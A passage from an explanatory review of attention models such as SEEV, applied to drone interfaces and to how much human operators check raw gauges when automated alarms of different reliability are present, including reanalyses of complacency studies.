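These scores aren't probabilities, because they add up to 14. The additive equation has the same problem. With all weights at 1, a display straight ahead with an expectancy of 1 and a value of 0.5 would have a "probability" of 1.5. The usual remedy is to divide each score by the total. The camera image and the map then each get 6/14, or 42.9%, and the gauges get 2/14, or 14.3%. If these are percentage dwell times, the pilot would spend about 86 seconds of a ten-minute flight looking at the gauges.

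The table shows how the shares change with other assumptions.

| Change | Scores (camera, map, gauges) | Camera image | Map | Gauges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 6, 2 | 42.9% | 42.9% | 14.3% |
| Effort of 1 subtracted from the gauges | 6, 6, 1 | 46.2% | 46.2% | 7.7% |
| Salience of 2 added to the gauges | 6, 6, 4 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Salience of 2 added to the camera image | 8, 6, 2 | 50.0% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
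| Camera image score multiplied by a salience of 2 | 12, 6, 2 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| Map value raised from 3 to 4 | 6, 8, 2 | 37.5% | 50.0% | 12.5% |
| Expectancy and value added | 5, 5, 3 | 38.5% | 38.5% | 23.1% |

Moving the gauges off to one side might add an effort of 1, which would nearly halve the looks they get but hardly change the looks at the two main windows. Effort affects low-scoring displays most because the same subtraction removes a larger fraction of their score. If the effort were 3, the gauges would score −1. A share of gaze can't be negative, so the modeller would have to treat the score as zero.

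A flashing border on the gauges would instead raise their share to 25%. Adding salience to the score gives any display the same boost, while multiplying the score by salience, as in Cassavaugh and colleagues' version, gives a far larger boost to a display that is already important.

The last two rows change only the model, not the workstation. Raising the map's value from 3 to 4 keeps the windows in the same order of value, but moves the map from a tie with the camera image to a clear lead. Adding expectancy and value instead of multiplying them raises the gauges' share from 14.3% to 23.1%, nearly as much as the flashing border does. Small differences between predicted shares therefore mean little unless the modeller had good reasons for the exact numbers.

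The example also assumed that each window serves only one task. Suppose the pilot also uses landmarks in the camera image to navigate, and the image's relevance to navigation is 0.5. For navigation, the prescriptive formula then adds 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3 to the camera image's original 6. The image's share rises to 9/17, or 52.9%, and the gauges' share falls to 11.8%, although nothing about the gauges has changed.

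### A simulated eye

Dividing scores by their total gives one set of shares for a whole flight, but it doesn't show the order in which the operator looks at the displays. To predict the order, modellers simulate an eye that moves from display to display. Steelman and McCarley (2017), in *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces*, describe SEEV as the four factors plus a probabilistic choice mechanism. At each step, the program scores every display given where the eye is, picks the next one at random with probability proportional to its score, and repeats. After enough steps, the share of time on each display settles to a long-run average, which is the predicted percentage dwell time.

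The result can differ from the simple calculation because effort depends on where the eye is. In the invented example, suppose that moving between the gauges and either of the other windows takes an effort of 1, and that moving between the camera image and the map takes none. When the eye is on the camera image or the map, the scores are 6, 6 and 1, so the chance of looking at the gauges next is 1 in 13. When the eye is on the gauges, staying takes no effort and leaving takes 1, so the scores are 5, 5 and 2 and the chance of staying is 1 in 6. If each look lasts the same time, the gauges get 8.5% of gaze in the long run. The simple calculation gave 7.7% because it included the effort of moving to the gauges but not the effort of leaving them.

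The simulation also predicts how often gaze moves from one area to another. In this example, about 21% of simulated gaze choices are moves from the camera image to the map, and only 3.5% are moves from the camera image to the gauges. Steelman-Allen and colleagues' N-SEEV makes the same kind of prediction and also estimates how many eye movements the operator needs to reach a new signal.

Before Gore and colleagues added SEEV to MIDAS, a table of probabilities determined where its simulated pilots looked. An experienced airline pilot helped work out how likely the captain and first officer were to look at each of ten places in each of eight phases of flight. For instance, the captain had a 5% chance of looking at the left front window during the descent, 90% during the landing and 50% while the aircraft was slowing on the runway. This method reproduces a known scanning pattern well, but it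 can't predict the effect of a new display, because nobody yet knows the probabilities.

In SEEV, the simulated pilot responds to events in the cockpit. Expectancy, effort and value range from 0 to 1, but salience can go up to 4. If all weights are 1, a display without an alert can't score more than 2, so a flashing alert outscores everything else. The alert keeps its extra score until the simulated pilot has looked at it and detected it.

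Gore and colleagues say that SEEV leaves less room for modellers' errors than the table, because they don't have to adjust probabilities whenever the task changes. Modellers do avoid that adjustment, but they still have to rate expectancy, relevance and importance for each situation. Because these ratings are about the displays and tasks, modellers can make them for a cockpit that no pilot has used.

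### Comparing drone interfaces with DECISIVE

DECISIVE, a project by the University of Massachusetts Lowell for the US Army, used SEEV to compare the interfaces of small drones meant for tunnels and buildings. Its method comes from Norton, Ahmadzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *DECISIVE Test Methods Handbook*. They score ten elements that may appear on the operator's screen. Six are targets in the camera image: four coloured Landolt Cs, which are rings with a gap like those in eye tests, and two pictures of hazard labels. The other four are readouts of altitude, heading, distance to the surface in front, and battery level. Each element gets a score of

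A = expectancy × salience × value ÷ effort

and its share of attention is A divided by the sum of all the scores. Salience depends on the element's colour, size and type, and effort on how far the eye has to move to see it. Expectancy depends on how often the element changes, and value on how much it matters to the mission. Dividing by effort avoids negative scores, but it means that effort can never be zero, even for the element the operator is already looking at. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) describes a model that computes shares in the same way and treats each share as the probability that the person is attending to that element at a given moment.

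To get the numbers, the tester hovers each drone one metre from a target, using laser pointers to check its position, and records five seconds of video with the target in the middle of the operator's screen. Filming every drone from the same distance makes the sizes and positions of the elements comparable. But five seconds of hovering show little about how often a readout changes in flight, so expectancy has to be estimated from another source. The procedure also has no scale for turning colour, size or importance into a number, which makes it hard for another laboratory to repeat the scoring exactly.

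The same team applied the method to six drones. *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report* (Norton, Ahmadzadeh and colleagues, 2022) lists a figure for each element and a total for each drone, and rates drones that total 5.0 or more as best in class. Two qualified, the Flyability Elios 2 (5.746) and the Skydio X2D (5.395). The Cleo Dronut had the lowest total, 3.951.

These totals can't be sums of attention shares, because shares always add up to 1. They look like raw scores that were never divided by their sum, so each element on the screen adds to the total. The Elios 2 was the only drone with all ten elements. The Dronut had none of the four readouts, but its six targets averaged 0.66, higher than the average on any other drone. The ranking therefore partly reflects how many elements each interface shows.

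Dividing by the totals gives a more useful comparison. The four readouts would get 29% of the operator's attention on the Elios 2, 26% on the Skydio and 18% on the Teal Golden Eagle. Whether a higher share is better depends on the mission. For flying the drone, the handbook classes the readouts as required information and the targets as only desired. For detecting hazards, it classes the targets as required and doesn't list battery level. The value factor is supposed to reflect this difference, but a single total for each drone can't.

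The method does not use an eye tracker, so its shares are predictions about the interface rather than records of where anyone looked. The handbook proposes checking these predictions by showing people videos of drone flights, pausing the videos, and asking questions about what was on the screen.

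## What does the model predict once the operator trusts the automation?

The drone pilot in the worked example had no alarm. Adding one to the gauges gives a modeller no obvious reason to change any of the four SEEV scores, because the bars still move at the same speed, the window is in the same corner, and a failed system matters as much as before. SEEV has no term for trust, so a modeller who sets expectancy from bandwidth alone will predict that the pilot looks at the gauges 14.3% of the time with or without the alarm.

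The weights describe the pilot, but each one applies to every display at once, so trust in one alarm has to enter through the scores of the display that the alarm covers. Those scores then depend partly on what the pilot believes about the alarm. If trusting the gauge alarm instead halved the pilot's weight for expectancy, it would also halve the pull of the camera image and the map, and in the version of SEEV that multiplies expectancy by value, none of the three shares would change.

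### Expecting nothing new behind a silent alarm

While the alarm is silent, the only useful thing a pilot can learn from the gauges is that a system has failed without setting off the alarm. This seldom happens if the alarm detects most failures. A simple way to represent this rarity is to multiply the gauges' expectancy by the share of failures that the alarm misses.

In the invented example, the gauges had an expectancy of 2 and a value of 1, and the camera image and the map scored 6 each. Without an alarm, the pilot would look at the gauges for about 86 seconds in ten minutes. An alarm that misses 3 failures in 10 cuts the gauges' expectancy to 0.6, so their share of gaze is 0.6/12.6, or 4.8%, which is about 29 seconds over ten minutes of silence. With 1 miss in 10, the share is 0.2/12.2, or 1.6%, which is about 10 seconds. With a perfect alarm, the pilot would not look at the gauges at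 all during the silence.

With a perfect alarm, the time saved goes to the camera image and the map, which each rise from 42.9% to 50%. The equal split comes from dividing every score by the total, and it may not be realistic. A pilot can always search the camera image a little longer, but once they know where the drone is, more time on the map doesn't help them.

This calculation applies only while the alarm is silent. It leaves out false alarms because they don't make that silence any less informative. Once the alarm sounds, the pilot has a good reason to look at the gauges, and those looks are in addition to the calculated ones.

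Strictly, the multiplier should be the share of failures that the pilot thinks the alarm misses. A pilot who believes that the alarm misses 1 failure in 10 when it really misses 3 will spend 1.6% of the time on the gauges. Most pilots have to estimate the miss rate from experience. Wickens and colleagues told their pilots only whether the alarm was perfect and, if it wasn't, whether its errors would mostly be misses or false alarms. The pilots met ten failures in the experiment, and never more than two on one leg of a mission. A modeller who enters the true miss rate is assuming that the pilots worked it out from what they were told and those ten failures.

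The calculation also assumes that the expectancy term reflects only what the operator expects. In the dial experiments, much of the apparent effect of bandwidth came from people noticing pointer movement in their peripheral vision, and pointers still move when an alarm is added. This probably makes little difference for slow bars like the drone's, but on a panel of fast needles an alarm might free less of the operator's gaze than the example suggests.

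### Gaining less from a check

Trust can also lower the value of the gauges. The priority of watching the onboard systems stays the same when the pilot gets an alarm, but the gauges become less relevant because the alarm supplies most of the same information. If their relevance drops from 1 to 0.1, their score drops from 2 to 0.2 and their share to 1.6%, as before. When the modeller multiplies expectancy by value, reducing either one by the same factor has the same effect.

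But the modeller should reduce only one of the two. If an alarm misses 3 failures in 10, reducing both would count that miss rate twice and give the gauges a share of 1.5% instead of 4.8%.

Sometimes only value changes. Suppose the drone switches to a spare fuel pump by itself whenever the main one fails. Failures are as frequent as before and the pilot still sees them only on the gauge, so expectancy stays at 2. Value falls because a pilot who trusts the switchover has less to lose by not looking.

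The choice between the two factors matters a lot if the modeller adds expectancy and value. The table gives the gauges' share of gaze for each version, with all weights set to 1.

| Failures the alarm misses | Multiplied, one factor reduced | Added, expectancy reduced | Added, relevance reduced | Added, both reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (no alarm) | 14.3% | 23.1% | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 3 in 10 | 4.8% | 13.8% | 18.7% | 8.3% |
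| 1 in 10 | 1.6% | 10.7% | 17.4% | 2.9% |
| None | 0% | 9.1% | 16.7% | 0% |

If only expectancy falls, the additive version predicts that the pilot spends 9.1% of the time looking at gauges that a perfect alarm has made redundant. If only relevance falls, the alarm barely changes the predicted looking time. A very reliable alarm pushes a display's expectancy or value close to zero, a case that Byrne and Kirlik's dials didn't cover. Recordings of pilots with such an alarm are therefore a better test of the two versions.

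### Waiting for the alert to call

An alert also changes salience. A conspicuous alert can reduce how often a pilot looks at a display between alerts, but SEEV's salience term can't produce this effect on its own. If salience belongs to events, as in MIDAS, the gauges have no salience while the alarm is silent, and their share stays at 14.3% unless something else changes. The reduction again comes from expectancy. A pilot who might overlook an alert has to allow for that as well as for the alarm's own misses, and so is less able to wait for it than a pilot who is sure to notice it.

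If the alarm never misses a failure but signals it with a small light that the pilot notices only 80% of the time, the pilot notices no warning for 20% of failures. The gauges' expectancy is then 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and their share is 0.4/12.4, or 3.2%. If the alarm also misses 1 failure in 10, the pilot notices no warning for 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28% of failures, and the share rises to 4.5%. Replacing the light with a loud sound that the pilot always notices brings the share back to 1.6%. So a more salient alert should make the pilot look at the gauges less between alerts and more just after one.

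*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) suggests that people do come to depend on such signals. In its experiment, lower-degree automation helped participants find information by highlighting aircraft that might be in conflict, while higher-degree automation did more of the deciding. Participants were worse at detecting failures of the higher-degree automation when the highlighting failed too, which suggests that they relied too much on the highlighting to direct their attention. In SEEV's terms, highlighting raises the salience of some aircraft and lowers the expectancy of trouble among the rest. Either effect could lead to missed failures, so we can't tell from the misses alone which one caused them.

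### The predicted order

In every column of the table above, the gauges get the most gaze with no alarm, less with an alarm that misses 3 failures in 10, less still with one that misses 1 in 10, and the least with a perfect alarm. The percentages come from invented scores, but any positive priorities would give the same order, as long as the pilot's estimate of the miss rate is roughly right.

An eye tracker can test this prediction, because the alarms in the example match the ones Wickens and colleagues gave their pilots. The first alarm was perfect, the second made three false alarms and missed one of the ten failures, and the third missed three and made one false alarm. The model therefore predicts that the false-alarm-prone group will look at the gauges slightly more than the perfect-alarm group, and that the miss-prone group will look at them more than either but less than pilots with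 no alarm.

Two things could change this order. False alarms may reduce reliance as well as compliance, which would move the false-alarm-prone group higher. Pilots who know that an alarm misses some failures may also check the gauges more than they would with no alarm, even though the alarm still catches most failures. The calculation cannot predict this increase, because multiplying expectancy by a share can never raise it.

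### Do missed failures prove complacency?

The model predicts that a pilot who trusts the automation will look at the gauges less. Researchers have argued since the 1990s about whether looking less is a fault.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) claimed to provide the first empirical evidence of how automation-induced complacency affects performance. Their participants did several tasks in a flight simulation while automation monitored the aircraft's systems, and they had to catch the failures it missed. They caught fewer when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring the systems was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was.

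That last result rules out the explanation that people can't see the failures or don't know what to look for. They missed failures because they had other things to do. SEEV predicts the same pattern. With only one display, the gauges' score is also the total, so they get all the gaze even if the alarm has reduced their score to 0.2. The alarm's reliability matters only when there are other windows to look at.

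Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that missed failures don't show that anyone was complacent. An operator with several tasks can't look at everything all the time, and will miss some failures even when dividing their looks in the best possible way. To establish complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the operator should have looked and show that they looked less often. Counting missed failures would also never reveal the opposite fault, looking too often, which Moray called scepticism.

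The objection leaves open whether Parasuraman and colleagues' participants sampled the displays well, because their evidence was about detection. Settling the question takes a record of where people looked and a calculation of where they should have looked.

### A price for every way of looking

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) attempted the calculation in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They modelled a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and assigned a cost to each participant's way of dividing attention. The best strategy has the lowest cost, and the extra cost of any other strategy measures its inefficiency. This gives researchers a standard that doesn't depend on whether the participant happened to catch a particular failure.

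Bagheri and Jamieson concluded from the model that the best sampling strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. They then applied the model to data from an earlier experiment. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, but their efficiency improved over time. Bagheri and Jamieson considered this improvement inconsistent with complacency as the explanation for the poor monitoring, because people lulled by automation that rarely failed would be expected to get worse as they got used to it.

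An operator with a nearly perfect alarm can look as often as one with a poor alarm, which seems strange. A simplified cost function, not Bagheri and Jamieson's own, shows how this can happen and when it stops.

Suppose a failure shows on the gauges for W seconds, after which it's too late to report it. In the drone simulation W was 30 seconds, and then the screen flashed red and a sound told the pilot that they had missed the failure. Let f be the number of failures per second that the alarm doesn't announce, L the loss from missing one, and C the cost of a look in time taken from other work. If the pilot looks every T seconds, and T is at least W, they catch a fraction W/T of these failures. The average cost per second is

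C/T + fL(1 − W/T) = fL + (C − fLW)/T

The best T depends on whether fLW is larger than C, the cost of a look. The product fW is the chance that a look finds an unannounced failure when the pilot looks once every W seconds, so fLW is the average value of such a look. If fLW is larger than C, the total falls as T gets shorter, until T equals W. Looking more often than that would raise the total without catching more failures. If fLW is smaller than C, the total falls as T gets longer, and the best policy is never to look.

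Suppose a system fails every five minutes and missing a failure is as bad as the effort of 200 looks. The benefit of looking every 30 seconds is then 20 times the effort without an alarm, 6 times with an alarm that misses 3 failures in 10, and twice with one that misses 1 in 10. In all three cases the pilot should look every 30 seconds. The best rate is the same over this wide range of reliability because it depends on how long a failure stays visible, not on how often one happens. But at 1 miss in 20 the benefit only just equals the effort, and with any better alarm the best rate drops straight to zero.

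The result depends on perfectly regular looks, which Senders already thought unrealistic. If the pilot looks at random moments, r times a second on average, the chance of missing a failure is e^(−rW), and the cheapest rate is

r = ln(fLW/C)/W

With the same numbers, the pilot should look every 10 seconds without an alarm, every 17 seconds if the alarm misses 3 failures in 10, and every 43 seconds if it misses 1 in 10, so reliability now makes a large difference. This version also illustrates Moray and Inagaki's point, because a pilot who looks at the best possible rate with the alarm that misses 1 in 10 still overlooks half of the failures that the alarm doesn't announce.

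In many real systems, a failure lasts longer than 30 seconds and does more damage the longer it goes unnoticed. If the damage grows by d per second, looking every T seconds has an average cost of C/T + fdT/2 per second, since a failure waits T/2 on average before the next look. The best interval is √(2C/(fd)), so the best rate of looking is proportional to the square root of f. An alarm that misses 1 failure in 10 therefore reduces the best rate to √0.1, or 32%, of its value without the alarm.

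Maintenance engineers face a similar problem when they decide how often to inspect a machine. Mathew (2004) states in *Optimal inspection frequency* that the inspection frequency must exactly match the equipment's failure rate, even as that rate changes over the equipment's life. If this rule holds for gauges, a pilot whose alarm misses 1 in 10 failures should look a tenth as often as without an alarm, because only the missed failures matter.

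| Assumption | Misses 3 in 10 | Misses 1 in 10 | Never misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure visible for 30 seconds, regular looks | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Failure visible for 30 seconds, random looks | 60% | 23% | 0% |
| Damage grows until someone looks | 55% | 32% | 0% |
| Looks match the failure rate (Mathew) | 30% | 10% | 0% |

The table gives the best rate of looking as a percentage of the best rate with no alarm. The best rate is independent of the alarm's reliability in only one of the four rows, and even there it changes when the alarm is very good. So Bagheri and Jamieson's conclusion is better understood as applying to a particular kind of task than as a general rule for monitoring automation.

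This affects how much the reanalysis can prove. If participants with highly reliable automation had higher costs because they looked too seldom, a standard that required less monitoring as reliability rose would have given them lower costs, and some of the monitoring counted as too infrequent would have been sensible. The improvement over time is also ambiguous. The cost reflects a participant's overall strategy, so it can fall because they got better at dividing attention among the manual tasks, even if they neglected the automated one as much as before.

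The choice of rule also determines whether the pilot in the SEEV example counts as complacent. Suppose 14.3% is the right share for the gauges without an alarm, and each look lasts as long as before. With an alarm that misses 1 failure in 10, the right share would be about 14.3%, 3.3%, 4.5% or 1.4% under the four rules in the table, in order. SEEV predicts a share of 1.6%, which is badly complacent by the first rule, somewhat complacent by the next two, and very slightly overcautious by Mathew's.

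### Complacency as a matter of attention

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later accepted part of the objection in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They define an operator as complacent only if the operator monitors the automation less often than some standard or optimal rate and this visibly affects the system's performance. But "some standard" is looser than what Moray and Inagaki asked for. If the standard were the rate at which people look without automation, nearly everyone who benefits from an alarm would be complacent.

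Their main proposal is that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of the same shift in attention. Automation bias is the tendency to go along with an automated aid, and it leads to two kinds of error. A drone pilot makes an omission error by not reporting a failure because the alarm stayed silent, and a commission error by reporting a failure that never happened because the alarm sounded and they didn't check the gauges.

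The shift comes from a combination of personal, situational and automation-related characteristics. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) had already listed several of them, including workload, the reliability and consistency of the automation, and the salience of the indicators that show what it is doing. In Parasuraman and Manzey's account, these characteristics make the operator more or less inclined to move attention away from the raw data, and the inclination grows if nothing bad happens. The account is partly a theory of how trust builds up over time, which a fixed set of SEEV scores can't represent.

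Parasuraman and Manzey's review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and found that simple practice didn't eliminate it. This is compatible with the idea that training makes people's scanning more like the prescriptive model. Training is supposed to reduce the influence of salience and effort, but the pilot in the alarm example neglects the gauges because of expectancy and value. An expert who knows that the alarm is reliable has good reason to give the gauges a low score, so practice with a reliable alarm should, if anything, make pilots look at the gauges less.

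The two accounts mostly agree about where the operator will look, but SEEV gives a number, while Parasuraman and Manzey explain which circumstances draw attention away from the raw data and which errors follow. Neither includes the losses from looking and from not looking, so neither can determine how much looking is enough.

### Later work

Researchers since then have generally kept the idea of a standard without calculating one. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, define complacency as sub-optimal monitoring of automation. They developed a questionnaire to measure a person's general tendency towards it, which they treat as similar to trust but distinct from it. If they're right, two pilots who trust an alarm equally may still check the gauges at different rates, and a single multiplier for trust will miss part of the difference between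 them.

Other models skip SEEV's four factors and predict monitoring directly from trust. *Modeling the Interplay Between Human Trust and Monitoring* (2022) estimates how likely a person is to monitor a system at a given level of trust, using data from a web-based study in which people supervised a robot worker. The model is purely descriptive, so it can show, for example, that people who trust the robot more watch it less, but not whether they should watch it more.

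Researchers still make the original inference. The 2025 paper on highlighted aircraft concluded that participants had relied too much on the highlighting because they detected fewer failures when it broke down. Moray and Inagaki would have asked how many failures an ideal participant would have caught, given that the highlighting had been worth following until then.

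## Do people's eyes leave the raw data when automation is reliable?

In most eye-tracking experiments, people look less at the raw data when they have a reliable alarm, though they rarely stop looking altogether. With an alarm that misses about three failures in ten, they seem to look at least as much as they would without one, and perhaps more. SEEV can't produce that last result, at least when the modeller handles trust as in the previous section.

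### Drone pilots and their gauges

Wickens and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the invented example. Each of their 39 student pilots flew one practice leg and nine more, either with no alarm or with one of the three alarms from the previous section, which missed none, one or three of the ten failures. The table gives the percentage dwell time on each window and the average delay before the pilots first looked at the gauges.

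| | No alarm | Perfect | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauges | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Camera image | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Map | 36.7% | 39.2% | 32.2% | 35.1% |
| Message box | 4.1% | 6.6% | 9.0% | 11.9% |
| Total | 103.8% | 110.2% | 108.9% | 111.1% |
| First look at the gauges | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |

The dwell times come from quiet stretches of flight, when the pilots weren't zooming in on a target. The delays come from busy stretches and run from the alert to the first look, or from the failure to the first look in the group with no alarm.

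The percentages in each column add up to more than 100%, which is impossible for shares of the same period, and the paper doesn't explain why. The message box may have a different denominator, since three of the four columns total between 99% and 100% without it, but the column for the perfect alarm still totals 103.6%. Dividing every figure by its column total gives the gauges 12.5%, 5.2%, 10.4% and 16.7%, from left to right. The order of the groups stays the same, so the error probably matters little for comparing them.

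The perfect alarm cut the time pilots spent looking at the gauges by more than half, and most of the saved time went to the camera image. Time on the map didn't differ significantly between the groups, so the pilots didn't split the saved time evenly, unlike those in the invented example. The extra time on the camera image doesn't seem to have helped the search much. In quiet stretches, pilots with the perfect alarm found 82% of the hidden targets, compared with 89% for pilots with no alarm.

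The scores in the example were invented, so it is fairer to compare relative changes in gaze than the raw percentages. This table shows gaze on the gauges as a percentage of its level with no alarm, for three versions of the SEEV calculation and for the real pilots.

| Alarm | Multiplied | Added, expectancy reduced | Added, relevance reduced | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 39% | 72% | 44% |
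| Misses 1 in 10 | 11% | 46% | 75% | 87% |
| Misses 3 in 10 | 33% | 60% | 81% | 143% |

All three versions put the three alarms in the right order, but none predicts that the miss-prone alarm would draw more gaze than no alarm. They also underestimate how much the pilots with the false-alarm-prone alarm looked at the gauges.

The perfect alarm is the best test of whether a model should add or multiply expectancy and value. Multiplying predicts that the pilots never look at the raw data. Adding, with expectancy reduced, predicts that they look 39% as much as they did unaided, which is close to the 44% that the eye tracker recorded. This supports adding, as the dial experiments did. But the pilots may not have quite believed that the alarm was perfect, and some of the looks in quiet stretches may have followed alerts. Either would keep the figure above zero even if multiplying is correct.

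The multiplying version can also be solved for the miss rate that would explain each group's gaze, assuming the other windows keep their scores. Pilots with the perfect alarm looked at the gauges as though it missed 38% of failures. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone alarm looked as though it missed 81%, when it really missed 10%. For the miss-prone alarm, the rate would have to be 140%, which is impossible. So pilots greatly underestimating how many failures their alarm caught could in principle explain the gaze of the first two groups, but not the third.

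### False alarms and the gauges

Under the simple theory, misses should reduce reliance and false alarms should reduce compliance. The compliance prediction holds up well. Pilots with the perfect alarm and pilots with the miss-prone one looked at the gauges about four seconds after an alert. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone alarm took 16 seconds, almost as long as pilots who had no alarm and had to discover the failure themselves.

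They also took longer to act once they had looked. In busy stretches they took an average of 23.3 seconds to report a failure, compared with 4.8 seconds for the pilots with the perfect alarm. The later first look accounts for 11.5 seconds of that gap. Wickens and colleagues think the pilots spent the remaining seven seconds or so checking the bars to make sure the alert was genuine.

This is hard to explain with models that score an alert's salience from its physical properties alone, as MIDAS does. The alarm sounded the same in all three groups, so such a model would predict equally quick looks. A distrusted alert evidently attracts less attention than a trusted one, so the modeller has to lower its score for either salience or the expectancy of finding a real failure.

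The evidence fits the reliance half of the theory less well. The false-alarm-prone alarm missed only one failure, yet pilots who had it looked at the gauges twice as much as those with the perfect alarm. The amount they looked did not differ significantly from that of pilots with no alarm. Wickens and colleagues suggest that the false alarms made the pilots distrust the system in general. If so, a modeller can't work out the gauges' expectancy from the miss rate alone, because false alarms also affect how much the operator trusts the alarm when it is silent.

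Operators looked at the camera image almost as much with the false-alarm-prone alarm (56.4%) as with the perfect one (58.7%), so the extra time on the gauges seems to have come mostly from the map.

### More looking than with no alarm

The group with the miss-prone alarm spent 18.6% of the time looking at the gauges, against 13.0% for the group with no alarm. That is about 34 more seconds in every ten minutes, even though the alarm was supposed to monitor the gauges.

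The evidence for this difference is weak, though. Wickens and colleagues report it as significant (t = 1.71, p < .05), but they give p = .06 for an almost identical t of 1.7 elsewhere in the same analysis. Both p-values are about what a one-tailed test would give, which counts only differences in the direction the researchers expected. A one-tailed test is hard to justify here, since the theory of reliance does not predict that an alarm will make people look more. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about .11. The groups were also small. The degrees of freedom imply that the gaze analysis covered about 30 of the 39 pilots, or seven or eight per group.

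If the difference is real, one explanation is that the alarm changed the value of the gauges as well as their expectancy. In busy stretches, the pilots with the miss-prone alarm caught only 58% of failures, compared with 92% for the pilots with no alarm, so they must have seen more of the red flashes that followed overlooked failures. Those flashes may have convinced them that the gauges mattered more than they had thought. They also knew from the start that their alarm's errors would mostly be misses, which gave them another reason to watch the gauges.

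But in the multiplying version, the value of the gauges would have to rise almost fivefold. An alarm that misses 3 failures in 10 cuts the gauges' expectancy to 0.3 of its original level, while matching the recorded gaze requires a score 1.4 times the original. It seems more likely that pilots don't reduce their expectancy in proportion to the miss rate when an alarm is this poor.

The extra looking may have cost the miss-prone group something on the camera image. They found 61% of the hidden targets in quiet stretches, compared with 89% for the pilots with no alarm, and took four seconds longer to do it. (Across the four groups, the difference in targets found was only marginally significant, at p = .10.)

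As Wickens and colleagues conclude, the extra looking did not help these pilots detect more failures. But the gaze data come from quiet stretches, where every group caught every failure, so looking more could not have improved detection. The miss-prone group did worse in busy stretches, for which there are no dwell times. They may have looked at the gauges a lot when they had time to spare and very little when they didn't.

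### How good does the alarm have to be?

An experiment with only three alarms can't show how reliable an alarm must be before people look less at the raw data. *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) covered more of the reliability range, using an updated version of the flight simulation in which Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had studied complacency. The 65 engineering students had to keep a drifting cursor on target with a joystick, pump fuel between tanks, and watch four engine gauges whose pointers moved at random around a central value. When an engine failed, its pointer jumped to a new position, and the student had ten seconds to press the matching key before the gauge reset.

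Four groups of 13 students had a visual alarm, a red signal above the gauges that meant one gauge was wrong but didn't show which. There were 16 failures in each ten-minute block, and the alarm caught 11, 12, 14 or 15 of them (68.75%, 75%, 87.5% or 93.75%), depending on the group. There were no false alarms. The fifth group had no alarm. Onnasch and colleagues told the students with alarms that they couldn't fully rely on them, but not how many failures the alarms would miss.

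Over three blocks, the students with the two best alarms spent the least time looking at the gauges, and that time hardly changed. Those with the 75% alarm looked somewhat more, but also at a steady rate. The students with the worst alarm and those with no alarm looked at the gauges more and more as the experiment went on. Overall, the students with the worst alarm looked at the gauges as much as those with no alarm, although the alarm caught more than two thirds of the failures.

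This partly agrees with the drone experiment. The worst alarm here missed about the same share of failures as the miss-prone drone alarm, and neither alarm reduced how much people looked at the raw data. Unlike the people in the drone experiment, the students didn't look more than the unaided group. This may be because the red flash raised the value of the drone's gauges, while the students got no feedback when they overlooked a failure. But the two tasks differ in so many ways that this is only a guess.

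The students' beliefs about the alarm don't explain the result either. After the second block, Onnasch and colleagues asked them to rate the alarm's reliability from 0% to 100%.

| Failures the alarm caught | Students' average estimate | Gaze on the gauges |
|---|---|---|
| 68.75% | 67% | Rising, about as much as with no alarm |
| 75% | 72% | Steady, somewhat higher than the two below |
| 87.5% | 80% | Steady and low |
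| 93.75% | 87% | Steady and low |

The students with the worst alarm estimated its miss rate almost exactly. They thought it missed about a third of failures, so the multiplying version of SEEV predicts that the gauges should have had about a third of their usual score. The students with the best alarm thought it missed 13% of failures when it actually missed 6%. A modeller who used the true miss rate would predict too little looking in that group, the mistake described in the previous section. Using the students' own estimates corrects this for good alarms but doesn't help with the bad one.

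How much operators look at the raw data seems to drop in a step as reliability rises past about 70%. Onnasch and colleagues chose their two lowest reliability levels to test this, because Wickens and Dixon's meta-analysis of 22 studies had found that automation less than about 70% reliable (confidence interval 65% to 75%) was worse than none. Unlike Onnasch and colleagues' study, most of those studies based their conclusion on performance rather than gaze.

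SEEV doesn't predict a step, but a step looks a bit like the best rule for operators who look at regular intervals for failures that stay visible for a fixed time. Under that rule, operators should keep looking at the same rate until the alarm is good enough for them to stop. The students with the worst alarm behaved as this rule recommends. The others didn't quite, because they looked less but didn't stop. Onnasch and colleagues compared only four alarms, so a smooth but steep decline would fit their data about as well as a step.

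Onnasch and colleagues also analyzed periods with and without an alert separately to see where the differences came from. The students with the worst alarm looked at the gauges more over time, but only while the alarm was silent. While an alert was showing, all four groups looked at the gauges to a similar extent, and a little less with each block. Misses reduced reliance but did not affect compliance, as Meyer's distinction implies for an alarm that never gives a false alert.

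### What the missed failures cost

The students with the worst alarm trusted it at first. In the first block they kept the cursor closest to its target, with an average error of 118, compared with 132 to 145 for the other groups. Their tracking got worse as they moved their gaze to the gauges, while the other groups' tracking improved. By the third block, all five groups had average errors between 125 and 130.

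So the students needed some time to learn how the alarm behaved, even though it missed five failures in every block. Someone with the best alarm had only one missed failure per block to learn from, and the miss-prone alarm in the drone experiment missed three failures in total. This makes it even more likely that the drone pilots relied on what the experimenters had told them.

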